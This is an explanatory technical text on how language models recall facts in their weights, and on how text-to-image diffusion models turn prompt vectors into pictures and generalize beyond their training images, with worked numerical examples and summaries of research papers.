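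The same numbers show what a single addition to the residual stream can do. Suppose that before the last attention step the vector was (0.5, 1). The scores would have been 1 for Paris, 1.5 for Lyon and −0.5 for banana, which makes Lyon the likeliest at 0.57. Attention then copies (1.5, 0) from the position of "France", which adds 3 points to Paris and 1.5 to Lyon, and Paris moves ahead. (Real models rescale the vector before scoring, so the contributions of separate layers do not add up quite so simply.)

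### When the two banks separate

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words like "bank" in three models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. They put each word into two sentences that used different senses of it, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between its two vectors at different layers. In Qwen2.5, the typical distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. The model's next-token predictions for the two sentences, however, kept diverging until the end. Two vectors from late layers can therefore be fairly similar and still lead to very different continuations, which is a problem for search tools that use cosine similarity to compare meanings.

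They also swapped the two vectors, which had little effect in the early layers. After a swap in Qwen2.5's middle layers, about two thirds of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. In the late layers 95% matched, but a high match is almost guaranteed there because few layers remain to change the vector before the prediction.

The distances probably overstate how much the vectors differ because of meaning. In the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", the model computes the vector at "bank" before it reaches "river". As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the vectors for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and did the same with similar pairs. In the middle layers of a Llama model, the typical distance was 0.22 for the control pairs and 0.55 for words with two senses. But each control pair used the same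 words in a different order, while the sentences with "bank" had different words around it, so some of the gap may come from the surrounding words.

*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) avoids the problem of word order by measuring activations at the end of the sentence, after all the evidence has appeared. It uses made-up words that each combine the senses of two real words. It also finds that models settle on a sense in the middle layers. Without helpful context, the vectors are closer to the more frequent sense, as the static vector for "bank" is.

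A model also takes a few layers to combine the tokens of a name into a single meaning. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work, in which researchers turned the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text at different layers. In the first two layers, the text described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 it described the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and in layer 6 it named Diana.

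### Looking for a fact in the weights

To find out how the vector at a word like "France" comes to contain information about Paris, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the largest GPT-2 model and recorded all its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but put back one of the original activations, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" this restored.

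The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 facts. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers add a subject's properties to the vector at its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the property needed to complete the prompt to the last position.

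To test the idea, they tried to change a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second matrix, *W*, as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. They averaged the activations for "Space Needle" inside the layer to get a key, *k*, and searched for a value, *v*, that made the model answer "Paris". In its simplest form, the edit is

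new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, while any key perpendicular to *k* gives the same result as before. The full version also uses statistics of keys from Wikipedia text to limit damage to other facts. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME produced the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

A successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. Edits worked well at every layer tested except the last.

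### One fact, several routes

Recent work has broadly confirmed the 2022 result, but not the idea that each fact has one location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. All four had an early site in the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token and a late site in attention at the position where the answer appears.

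Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention layers contributed more to recalling facts than feed-forward layers did. Their evidence for this was mixed, since corrupting those attention layers barely reduced the effect, but switching off their output completely did point to attention.

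The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris leads to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third phrasing. Tracing is also harder in many of the largest models, which split each feed-forward layer into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore measures each expert's contribution separately.

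Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, make the strongest case against the idea that models retrieve a fact at a single location. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a route, a set of layers that all had to process the name for the answer to be "German". They inserted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates everywhere else up to that point. Over 2,000 facts per model, the route had about six steps on average in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding table as one, and it often skipped layers. In about 80% of cases, they found a second route, usually through deeper layers, that also produced the right answer.

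Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may never use these second routes without intervention. Even so, the need for several steps would explain the puzzle about editing, because changing any step the answer depends on can alter the answer, wherever the fact came from.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this but is compatible with it. In one Qwen model, reversing the output of a single neuron (one key-value pair) suppressed facts about Barack Obama and left those about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Similar edits worked for 131 of 200 well-known people and places, though the evidence from six other models was weaker. The neuron affected many different facts about Obama and also responded to misspellings of his name, so it probably helps identify him, and later steps can then supply the facts.

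In all these accounts, only the weights permanently store the association between France and Paris. No activation needs to encode it while the model processes a pancake recipe. When a text about France produces activations that match the relevant keys, the model computes a vector that encodes the association.

### A separate table for facts

Some 2026 models make this easier to observe, because they have large tables dedicated to short sequences of tokens. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced the design, which they call Engram. At certain layers, the program converts the last two or three tokens at each position into row numbers by a fixed formula and fetches those rows. A learned matrix turns them into a key *k* and another turns them into a value *v*. The model then computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the key and the running vector, both rescaled to a standard size:

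gate = σ(h · k / √d)

The layer multiplies *v* by the gate and adds the result to the residual stream. The original version adjusts the result slightly before adding it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion numbers in two such modules, which also use sequences of four tokens.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in an earlier model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Some of the loss may come from running the model in a way it was never trained for, as they note, but that should have hurt reading comprehension too. The tables also seem to reduce the processing needed in the early layers, since activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of a comparable model without tables.

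In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with questions about little-known subjects. Accuracy fell from about 52% to 16%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". With heavily compressed tables, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

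Context also affects the gate. For the phrase "a good", the same row's strength (the sum of its squared gates) was 57 times as large in "The key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

These experiments show how specific an association in the weights can be, though they do not establish where models without such tables store their facts. In a sample of 115 million tokens, the rows for "Pianoplayers" came up at most 15 times, compared with about half a million for those at "The". The word "pattern" does not fit well for a link between one novel and its author, which a model can learn only from the few texts that mention both. But as with Hinton's family facts, a correct answer does not show whether the model holds a copy of any of those texts.

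## How the vectors of a prompt shape an image

A language model learns only how words relate to other words. To draw a fox from the word "fox", an image model also needs vectors that relate words to what things look like, which are learned from pictures with captions. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, for example, trains two networks to match captions with their pictures. CLIP cannot draw, but some image generators, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion, used its text network to turn prompts into vectors.

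### Matching pictures with captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP's image network turns each image into a vector. Its text network, a transformer, processes the caption, and the activation at a marker after the last word represents the whole text. Two learned matrices map these vectors into a shared space, where both have the same number of entries. The program then scales them to a length of 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity.

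Training compares every image in a batch with every caption. With three pairs, the similarities might be:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Photo of the cat | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Photo of the bus | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The correct pairs are on the diagonal. The program multiplies all the similarities by a learned factor, say 10, and applies softmax to each row. The photo of the dog then has scores of 3, 2 and 0, which give its own caption a probability of 0.71. As in next-token prediction, the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.35. The errors for the cat and the bus are 0.41 and 0.09, so the average over the rows is 0.28.

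The program then does the same for each column, to find the right image for each caption. This can give a different result. The photo of the cat is closest to the correct caption, but that caption is equally close to the photo of the dog, so the correct photo gets a probability of only 0.47. The average error over the columns is 0.34. The loss, which training tries to lower, is the mean of the two averages:

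loss = ½ (average of −log P(correct caption for each image) + average of −log P(correct image for each caption))

The loss here is 0.31. Backpropagation lowers it by adjusting both networks so that the similarities on the diagonal rise and the others fall. This is called contrastive training. Word2vec also learns from real and false pairs, but CLIP takes its false pairs from the rest of the batch. Each of its batches had 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion false pairings.

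Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, which is harder because many different texts could accompany the same picture. The transformer trained to do this learned to recognize objects three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive task made it four times as efficient.

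After training, CLIP can classify a photo by comparing the photo's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, it matched the accuracy of an established classifier, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled examples that ResNet-50 had trained on. CLIP extends Firth's idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it, because it also learns from the pictures that accompany the text.

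### From pixels to latents

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual design for generating an image from such vectors. It combines an autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser.

The autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into latents, and a decoder, which turns latents back into a picture. Rombach and colleagues trained it first and then left it unchanged. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use this design. Their encoder takes a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three color values each, or 786,432 numbers, and turns it into 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. Each position corresponds roughly to a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

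Compression loses little that people would notice, because most of the data in a digital image describes very fine detail. Rombach and colleagues compared different amounts of compression. Denoisers learned slowly when they worked on pixels or on images shrunk only by half in each direction. Shrinking by a factor of 32 lost too much information, and factors of 4 and 8 worked best.

The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. In Rombach and colleagues' own text-to-image model, it was a transformer that trained together with the denoiser on 400 million captioned images, without CLIP. For each training image, the error is

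‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, z the noisy latents, t the strength of the noise, c the prompt's vectors and ε̂ the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Backpropagation passes through the denoiser into the text encoder. If a slightly different vector for "fox" would have made the noise in a picture of a fox easier to estimate, training moves it that way. Words and pictures can therefore come to share a space without any explicit matching task.

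Generating a picture took 250 denoising steps in one of Rombach and colleagues' tests. The text vectors stay the same throughout, and the decoder runs only once, at the end.

### How words affect a patch

The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. The calculation is the same as in a language model, but the queries come from the image and the keys and values from the text:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

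*Q* has one row for each image position, while *K* and *V* have one row for each token of the prompt. As before, *d* is the number of entries in a query.

Take one patch and three tokens from the prompt "a fox in snow under the moon". If *d* is 64 and the dot products of the patch's query with the three keys are 24, 8 and 0, dividing by √64 gives scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Token | Score | e^score | Weight | Value vector |
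|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 | (1, 0) |
| snow | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| moon | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.80, 0.11), which comes mostly from "fox". The denoiser adds this sum to the patch's vector. A patch near the bottom of the picture may score highest for "snow" and receive mostly that token's value. The denoiser repeats the calculation in several layers and at every denoising step, so the weights can change as the picture forms.

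### Exaggerating the prompt's effect

Most image generators also amplify the prompt's influence by a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the program leaves out the caption of some randomly chosen images, so the denoiser learns to estimate noise with or without one. When it generates a picture, the program computes both estimates at every step and combines them:

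guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt

*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the same rule in a form that is easier to picture. The program starts from the estimate without the prompt and adds *s* times the difference the prompt makes, where *s* equals 1 + *w*. If the estimate for one latent number is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, an *s* of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, well beyond the 0.3 that the denoiser estimated with the prompt.

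The rule has a statistical interpretation. With perfect estimates, the difference between them would show how to change the noisy picture so as to increase the ratio

P(picture given the prompt) / P(picture)

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the picture and the prompt. Guidance therefore favors pictures that are much more likely with this prompt than in general. Ho and Salimans caution that real denoisers make imperfect estimates, so the difference may not exactly match any such ratio.

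Guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. In Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, a guidance scale *s* of 1.5 lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 23.3 to 12.6. This distance measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones.

### A new word from a few photographs

If images depend on text vectors in this way, a suitable vector should represent even an object that has no word of its own. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Image is Worth One Word* with a method called textual inversion. They used three to five photos of a particular object, such as a sculpture or toy, and added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Rombach and colleagues' model. The new word's vector started as a copy of the vector for a general word like "sculpture".

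The program then ran the usual training procedure on the few photos, with captions such as "A photo of" followed by the new word, but it kept all the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the new vector, over 5,000 steps. The result is a soft token, a vector that matches no real word.

The pictures reproduced details that are difficult to put into words. For comparison, Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object in up to 12 or up to 30 words, so that an artist could recreate it. Pictures made from these descriptions had the main features but missed details like the color pattern of a teapot. The new word also worked in other sentences, such as a request for an oil painting of the object. The model could draw a bowl learned this way with food in it, though the training captions had not mentioned what bowls are for.

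So a single vector fed into the text encoder can specify an object quite closely when the fixed weights supply everything else, though the pictures could still differ from the original. The experiment doesn't show that the vectors of ordinary words contain this much visual detail, because the program searched specifically for a vector that reproduced the photos.

### Which word governs which region

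A word's cross-attention weights across the picture form a map of where that word has its effect. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, examined these maps in Imagen, a Google model. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the weights for "bear" and "bird" were each highest where that animal appeared. The maps already showed the picture's layout in the early denoising steps, when the picture was still mostly noise.

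Hertz and colleagues tested whether the maps determine the layout. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, then replaced "lemon" in the prompt with a word for another kind of cake and started from the same random noise. The new picture had a completely different composition. When they also replaced the new attention weights with those from the first picture, but kept the values from the new prompt, the composition stayed the same and only the type of cake changed. The weights therefore largely determined where each word had its effect, while the values determined what it added.

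When Hertz and colleagues asked for a car but reused the attention maps from a picture of a bicycle at every step, the model drew a bicycle. Reusing the maps only in the early steps kept the general composition and left the model free to draw a car. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect of one word by multiplying its attention weights by a number between −2 and 2. Doing this for "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" made the ball more or less fluffy.

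The evidence consists mainly of example pictures, which do not show how often the edits succeed. But changing the maps changed the layout, so the maps help shape the image.

### Red cubes and blue spheres

For the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", the model has to connect each color with the right object, which researchers call binding. Image models have often failed at this, for example by swapping the colors. In cross-attention, a patch in the sphere may give too much weight to "red". The text vectors can also cause the error, because contrastive training has a known weakness in teaching encoders which color belongs to which object.

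In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP an image and two captions with the same words in a different order. In one example, the correct caption mentioned a crouched cat and an open door, and the wrong one swapped the two adjectives. CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For spatial relations, such as a dog behind a tree or a tree behind a dog, it was correct 56% of the time.

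Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to the training task, which seldom requires word order. In the example with three captions, the word "dog" is enough to find the right photo. Even in a batch of 32,768, few other captions are likely to contain the same words in a different arrangement. To test their explanation, they shuffled the words of the captions in standard collections, and most models matched them with the right images almost as well as before. Adding captions with their words in the wrong order to the false pairs during training made the models better at handling attributes and relations.

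The claim that models learn only surface associations is fairly close to the truth for how CLIP matches pictures with texts, but its image and text networks each encode more than this. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes to name the color of a given object in scenes with two objects. They tested the probes on combinations of color and object that were absent from the training examples. With eight possible colors, the probes were right 96% of the time for image vectors and 100% for text vectors. On the same scenes, CLIP itself chose the correct caption over one with swapped colors only 56% of the time.

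The result for text is less impressive than it looks, because probes also did well on encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to register which colors were present without linking them to objects. The probes reached 85% on those encoders' text vectors and 66% on their image vectors. But multiplying CLIP's text vectors by one learned matrix improved its matching of text to images, which supports the view that the vectors already contained information about which color belonged to which object, and that the comparison between them did not use it.

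According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP's vector for a one-sentence caption keeps 98% of the signal that the words carry about color, but only 52% of the signal about spatial relations. Encoders with wider vectors did no better. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the problem lies in the geometry, because even ideal encoders could not place all images and texts so that cosine similarity correctly reflects their content, which attributes belong to which objects, and where those objects are.

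These findings apply only partly to image generators. Cross-attention can use a vector for every token in the prompt, while CLIP's matching uses one vector for the whole caption. The denoiser also learns how to use the text vectors, so it does not depend on their cosine similarity with images. Still, Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that CLIP's weakness carried over to generators that used its text encoder. They noted that Imagen, which used the language model T5 instead, did better on such prompts.

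### Language models, joint transformers and image tokens

Developers have since moved in that direction. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system whose text encoder is Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images. The encoder's weights are fixed, and it can process prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens, compared with 76 for CLIP's text encoder. The denoiser is a joint transformer, which places text tokens and image positions in one sequence. Text and image can attend to each other, so the vectors for the words can change as the picture takes shape, whereas in the older design they stay fixed.

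The captions have also improved. The Qwen team's training captions describe objects, their spatial relations and any writing in the picture, and a special type of caption describes the relations in diagrams. More detailed captions make binding matter more during training, because the colors of the cube and the sphere help the model estimate the noise only if it connects each color with the right shape. The system still uses CLIP, but only to discard training images that do not match their captions.

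Some models generate pictures much as language models generate text. An encoder turns each patch of a training picture into a vector, and the program replaces that vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. The entry's number is the patch's token. The model then learns to predict the tokens one after another, usually row by row from the top left, as *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes. One drawback, according to the paper, is that training treats only the actual next token as correct, although a different one could have led to an equally plausible picture.

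*BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a developers' report, describes a model that combines both approaches. The model predicts 729 tokens for a 384 × 384 pixel image, and its activations at those tokens then guide a diffusion model that produces the final image. *LongCat-Next* (2026) goes further, with one model trained to predict text, image and audio tokens in a single sequence. In such a model, the words of the prompt and the parts of the image pass through the same layers, so it needs no separate text encoder.

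The design of the leading commercial models is often unknown. OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, token prediction or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode", in which the system reasons about the prompt and can search the web before producing a picture.

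### How well current models follow a prompt

Much of the published evidence of progress on binding comes from a test called GenEval. It averages accuracy on six tasks, such as counting objects, placing them correctly and giving each of several objects the right color (*Normalizing Trajectory Models*, 2026). Scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models (Hu, Bell and Zheng, *GenOlympiad*, 2026).

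The exact figures are unreliable and can be too high or too low. *i1* (2026) warns that many developers fine-tune on a set of images that raises GenEval scores without improving other results. But the program that checks the pictures often rejects correct ones. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that the checker had failed and classified 190 as correct. A simple prompt with two colored objects now probably gives the right picture most of the time.

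Prompts that list more objects are harder to follow. *SANEval* (2026) scores models on how well the colors and shapes in a picture match the prompt. Between prompts with one object and prompts with more than ten, the color score for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.45, and its shape score fell from 0.41 to 0.10. For Google's Imagen 4.0 Ultra, the color score fell from 0.66 to 0.50 and the shape score from 0.43 to 0.22. Binding cannot explain the whole shortfall, because scores are low even for a single object, which has nothing to be confused with. The decline as objects are added is better evidence of a binding problem.

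GenEval 2, which replaced the saturated original, has 800 prompts at eight levels of complexity (*UniEvo-VL* (2026)). The open model FLUX.2-dev scores at least 0.95 on 18.8% of them, according to *CAST* (2026). Letting a system inspect and correct its pictures helps. The system described in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) does this with up to five rounds of generation or editing and scores 84.3 out of 100 on the whole test.

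Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts to find the limits of the strongest models. One is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 23.9% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9%.

When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 passed 33.0%. The gain was largest for prompts that require a calculation, like the one with the dice, where the pass rate rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Many of those failures therefore came from missing detail in the prompt, since the same image model succeeded once the text described what to draw. For spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, the pass rate fell from 18.4% to 12.5% after rewriting. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, passed 40.5%, more than any of the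 image models, though its pictures were less attractive.

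## What an image model learns about images

The prompt's vectors specify what to draw, but the weights must encode what foxes and snow look like. Training adjusts those weights to lower the denoiser's average error on the training pictures. For any finite training set, a formula gives the denoiser with the lowest possible error. That denoiser can only reproduce training pictures, so a model that makes new ones cannot have reached that minimum error.

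### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

Suppose the training program picks a training picture at random and adds noise of strength *s* to every pixel. Any of the training pictures could have produced the noisy result, *x*, but those closest to it are the most likely. With the usual bell-shaped noise, the probability that *x* came from training picture xᵢ is proportional to

e^(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s²)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the training pictures, weighted by these probabilities:

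best estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights are a softmax, so the calculation resembles attention, with the training pictures as both keys and values.

The smallest example has pictures of one pixel and a training set of two, with brightness −1 and +1. Here +1 is e^(2x/s²) times as likely as −1 to be the source of *x*, and the weighted average simplifies to

best estimate = tanh(x / s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Take a noisy value of 0.5. If the noise strength is 1, the weights are 0.73 for +1 and 0.27 for −1, and the estimate is 0.46. If the noise strength is 0.3, nearly all the weight is on +1, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. Generation ends at very low noise, so the final pixel is either −1 or +1 and never a new value in between.

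The same happens with full-sized pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that the closer the emerging picture is to one training picture, the more weight that training picture gets in the next estimate, which then pulls the emerging picture even closer to it. Real models sometimes reproduce training pictures, but most of what they generate is new.

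### Two models with no training pictures in common

Training two models on different examples is one way to find out what they have learned beyond those examples. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained one denoiser on each of two sets of celebrity photos with no pictures in common. Each model then generated a face from the same random noise.

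When trained on 1 to 100 pictures each, the two models reproduced faces from their own training sets. With 1,000 pictures each, they generated faces that resembled a training face but were distorted in places. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly the same face as each other, and it didn't resemble any picture in their training sets.

The result barely depended on which examples the model had seen, which is strong evidence that regularities come from many examples together. Whether a model holds copies depends on the amount of data. The same network copied its training pictures when there were 100 of them, but not when there were 100,000. The larger set had 84 pixels for every weight in the network, which left little room for copies.

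A sample of 100,000 is still tiny compared with the number of possible pictures, so the network must favor certain kinds of solution from the start. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoiser in effect splits a noisy picture into patterns and multiplies each by a factor between 0 and 1. Ideally, this factor is

c² / (c² + s²)

where *c* is the strength of the pattern in the clean picture. If the noise strength is 1, a pattern of strength 3 keeps 90% of its size and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20%. The patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas, and they were different for every picture.

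To test whether the network favors such waves even when they do not help, the researchers trained it on simple pictures of disks that vary in only five ways, such as position and size. An ideal denoiser therefore needs just five patterns when there is little noise. The network found those five but also kept some unnecessary waves, which made its estimates worse. The researchers also scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. This removes no information, but the network did much worse on the scrambled faces, where neighboring pixels no longer came from the same part of the face.

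The preference for waves may be specific to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of this preference in these networks, but not in transformers.

### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts individual pictures. It assumes that a convolutional network estimates each pixel from only a small patch around it, without using the patch's position in the picture. The best denoiser with these two limitations uses almost the same formula as before, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures. Its estimate for a pixel is a weighted average of the central pixels of patches from every position in every training picture. Different parts of the new picture can therefore come to match different training pictures.

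Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The perfect denoiser could generate only those two pictures. The patch denoiser can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the same color as the majority of its patch. This includes vertical stripes two pixels wide, because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the center pixel, but not stripes one pixel wide. The training set contained no stripes. The number of pictures the patch denoiser can generate grows exponentially with picture size.

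Kamb and Ganguli compared this theory with trained networks on four collections of small pictures, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. They started the network and the formula from the same noise and measured how much of the variation in the network's pixels the formula accounted for. For the best-matched network on each collection, the typical value was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula needs no training of its own, but it uses the patch size at each noise level from the trained network. Patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels across by the end.

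The theory also explains why models trained on pictures of clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three sleeves. When the patches are small, distant parts of the picture develop separately, so nothing ensures that the garment has the right number of legs or sleeves. The formula made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise.

The claim that models learn only surface associations is nearly true of these small networks. Making a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbors requires no information about legs or trousers as such.

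Most image generators also have self-attention layers, which let every position in the picture draw on every other. This breaks the theory's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli still tested their formula on a published model with self-attention, trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. On 100 pictures, the formula's typical match with the model's output was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser that only copies. In the largest group of pictures, the model seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a coherent, recognizable object, often by separating it from the background and smoothing the background. They have no formula for this step.

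Other work suggests that generators rely heavily on nearby parts of the picture. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) finds that averages over training patches match real denoisers better than the perfect denoiser does, except at high noise. In *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025), researchers limited every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion to a window of 13 × 13 positions, and the pictures remained coherent. That result is weaker evidence for the patch theory than it may seem, because information can still travel beyond the window by passing through several layers.

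### Whether locality comes from the network or the pictures

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small patches to the design of convolutional networks, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute them to the training pictures. They point out that transformers also make new pictures, without any built-in preference for nearby pixels, and that many convolutional networks can in principle use the whole picture.

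Their argument rests on the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only multiplies pixels by fixed numbers and adds the results. Two pixels are enough to show how it works. Suppose that both vary with a variance of 1 around an average of zero, that their correlation is 0.9, and that the noise also has a variance of 1. What the pixels have in common then has a variance of 1.9, and the difference between them has a variance of 0.1. The filter shrinks each by the rule given above, so it keeps 1.9 / 2.9 = 66% of the common part and 0.1 / 1.1 = 9% of the difference. Written out for the first pixel, this gives

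estimate = 0.37 × (its own noisy value) + 0.28 × (its neighbor's noisy value)

The neighbor's share would be zero if the pixels were unrelated, and it shrinks as the noise decreases. With a noise variance of 0.01, the pixel's own share is 0.95 and the neighbor's is 0.04. So any denoising network should rely on nearby pixels because they are similar, and on a smaller area as the noise decreases.

The theory makes different predictions for different collections of pictures. In varied photos, the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on their distance, and the trained networks used compact patches. In centered portraits, the two eyes resemble each other, and the estimate for one eye also depended on the other. Lukoianov and colleagues then added correlations between distant pixels to the training pictures, using changes too slight for people to notice. The trained networks picked up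 these correlations, which is good evidence that the data can determine which pixels a denoiser uses.

The Wiener filter alone matched trained networks better than earlier formulas based on the perfect denoiser, including Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula. Replacing the square patches in that formula with areas calculated from the data gave an even closer match.

That does not make the network's design irrelevant. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained slightly different versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The network was a U-Net, a common design that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again:

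| Version of the network | Pictures it generated |
|---|---|
| Three shrinking stages (standard) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four stages, so each pixel depends on a wider area | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two stages, so each pixel depends on a smaller area | Badly distorted faces |
| Three stages, but fewer numbers per position | Blurred faces |
| Three stages, with opposite edges of the picture joined | Facial features without regard to position |

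All versions were trained on the same data, so the data's statistics cannot explain the differences. Patch size cannot explain all of them either, because the area each pixel could depend on was the same in the standard version and the last two. Levine and Weiss also prove that a model with a linear denoiser, such as the Wiener filter, generates pictures that reflect only the average of the training pictures and the correlations between their pixels. Such a model can therefore match a trained network's output closely on average but be unable to generate sharp, varied faces.

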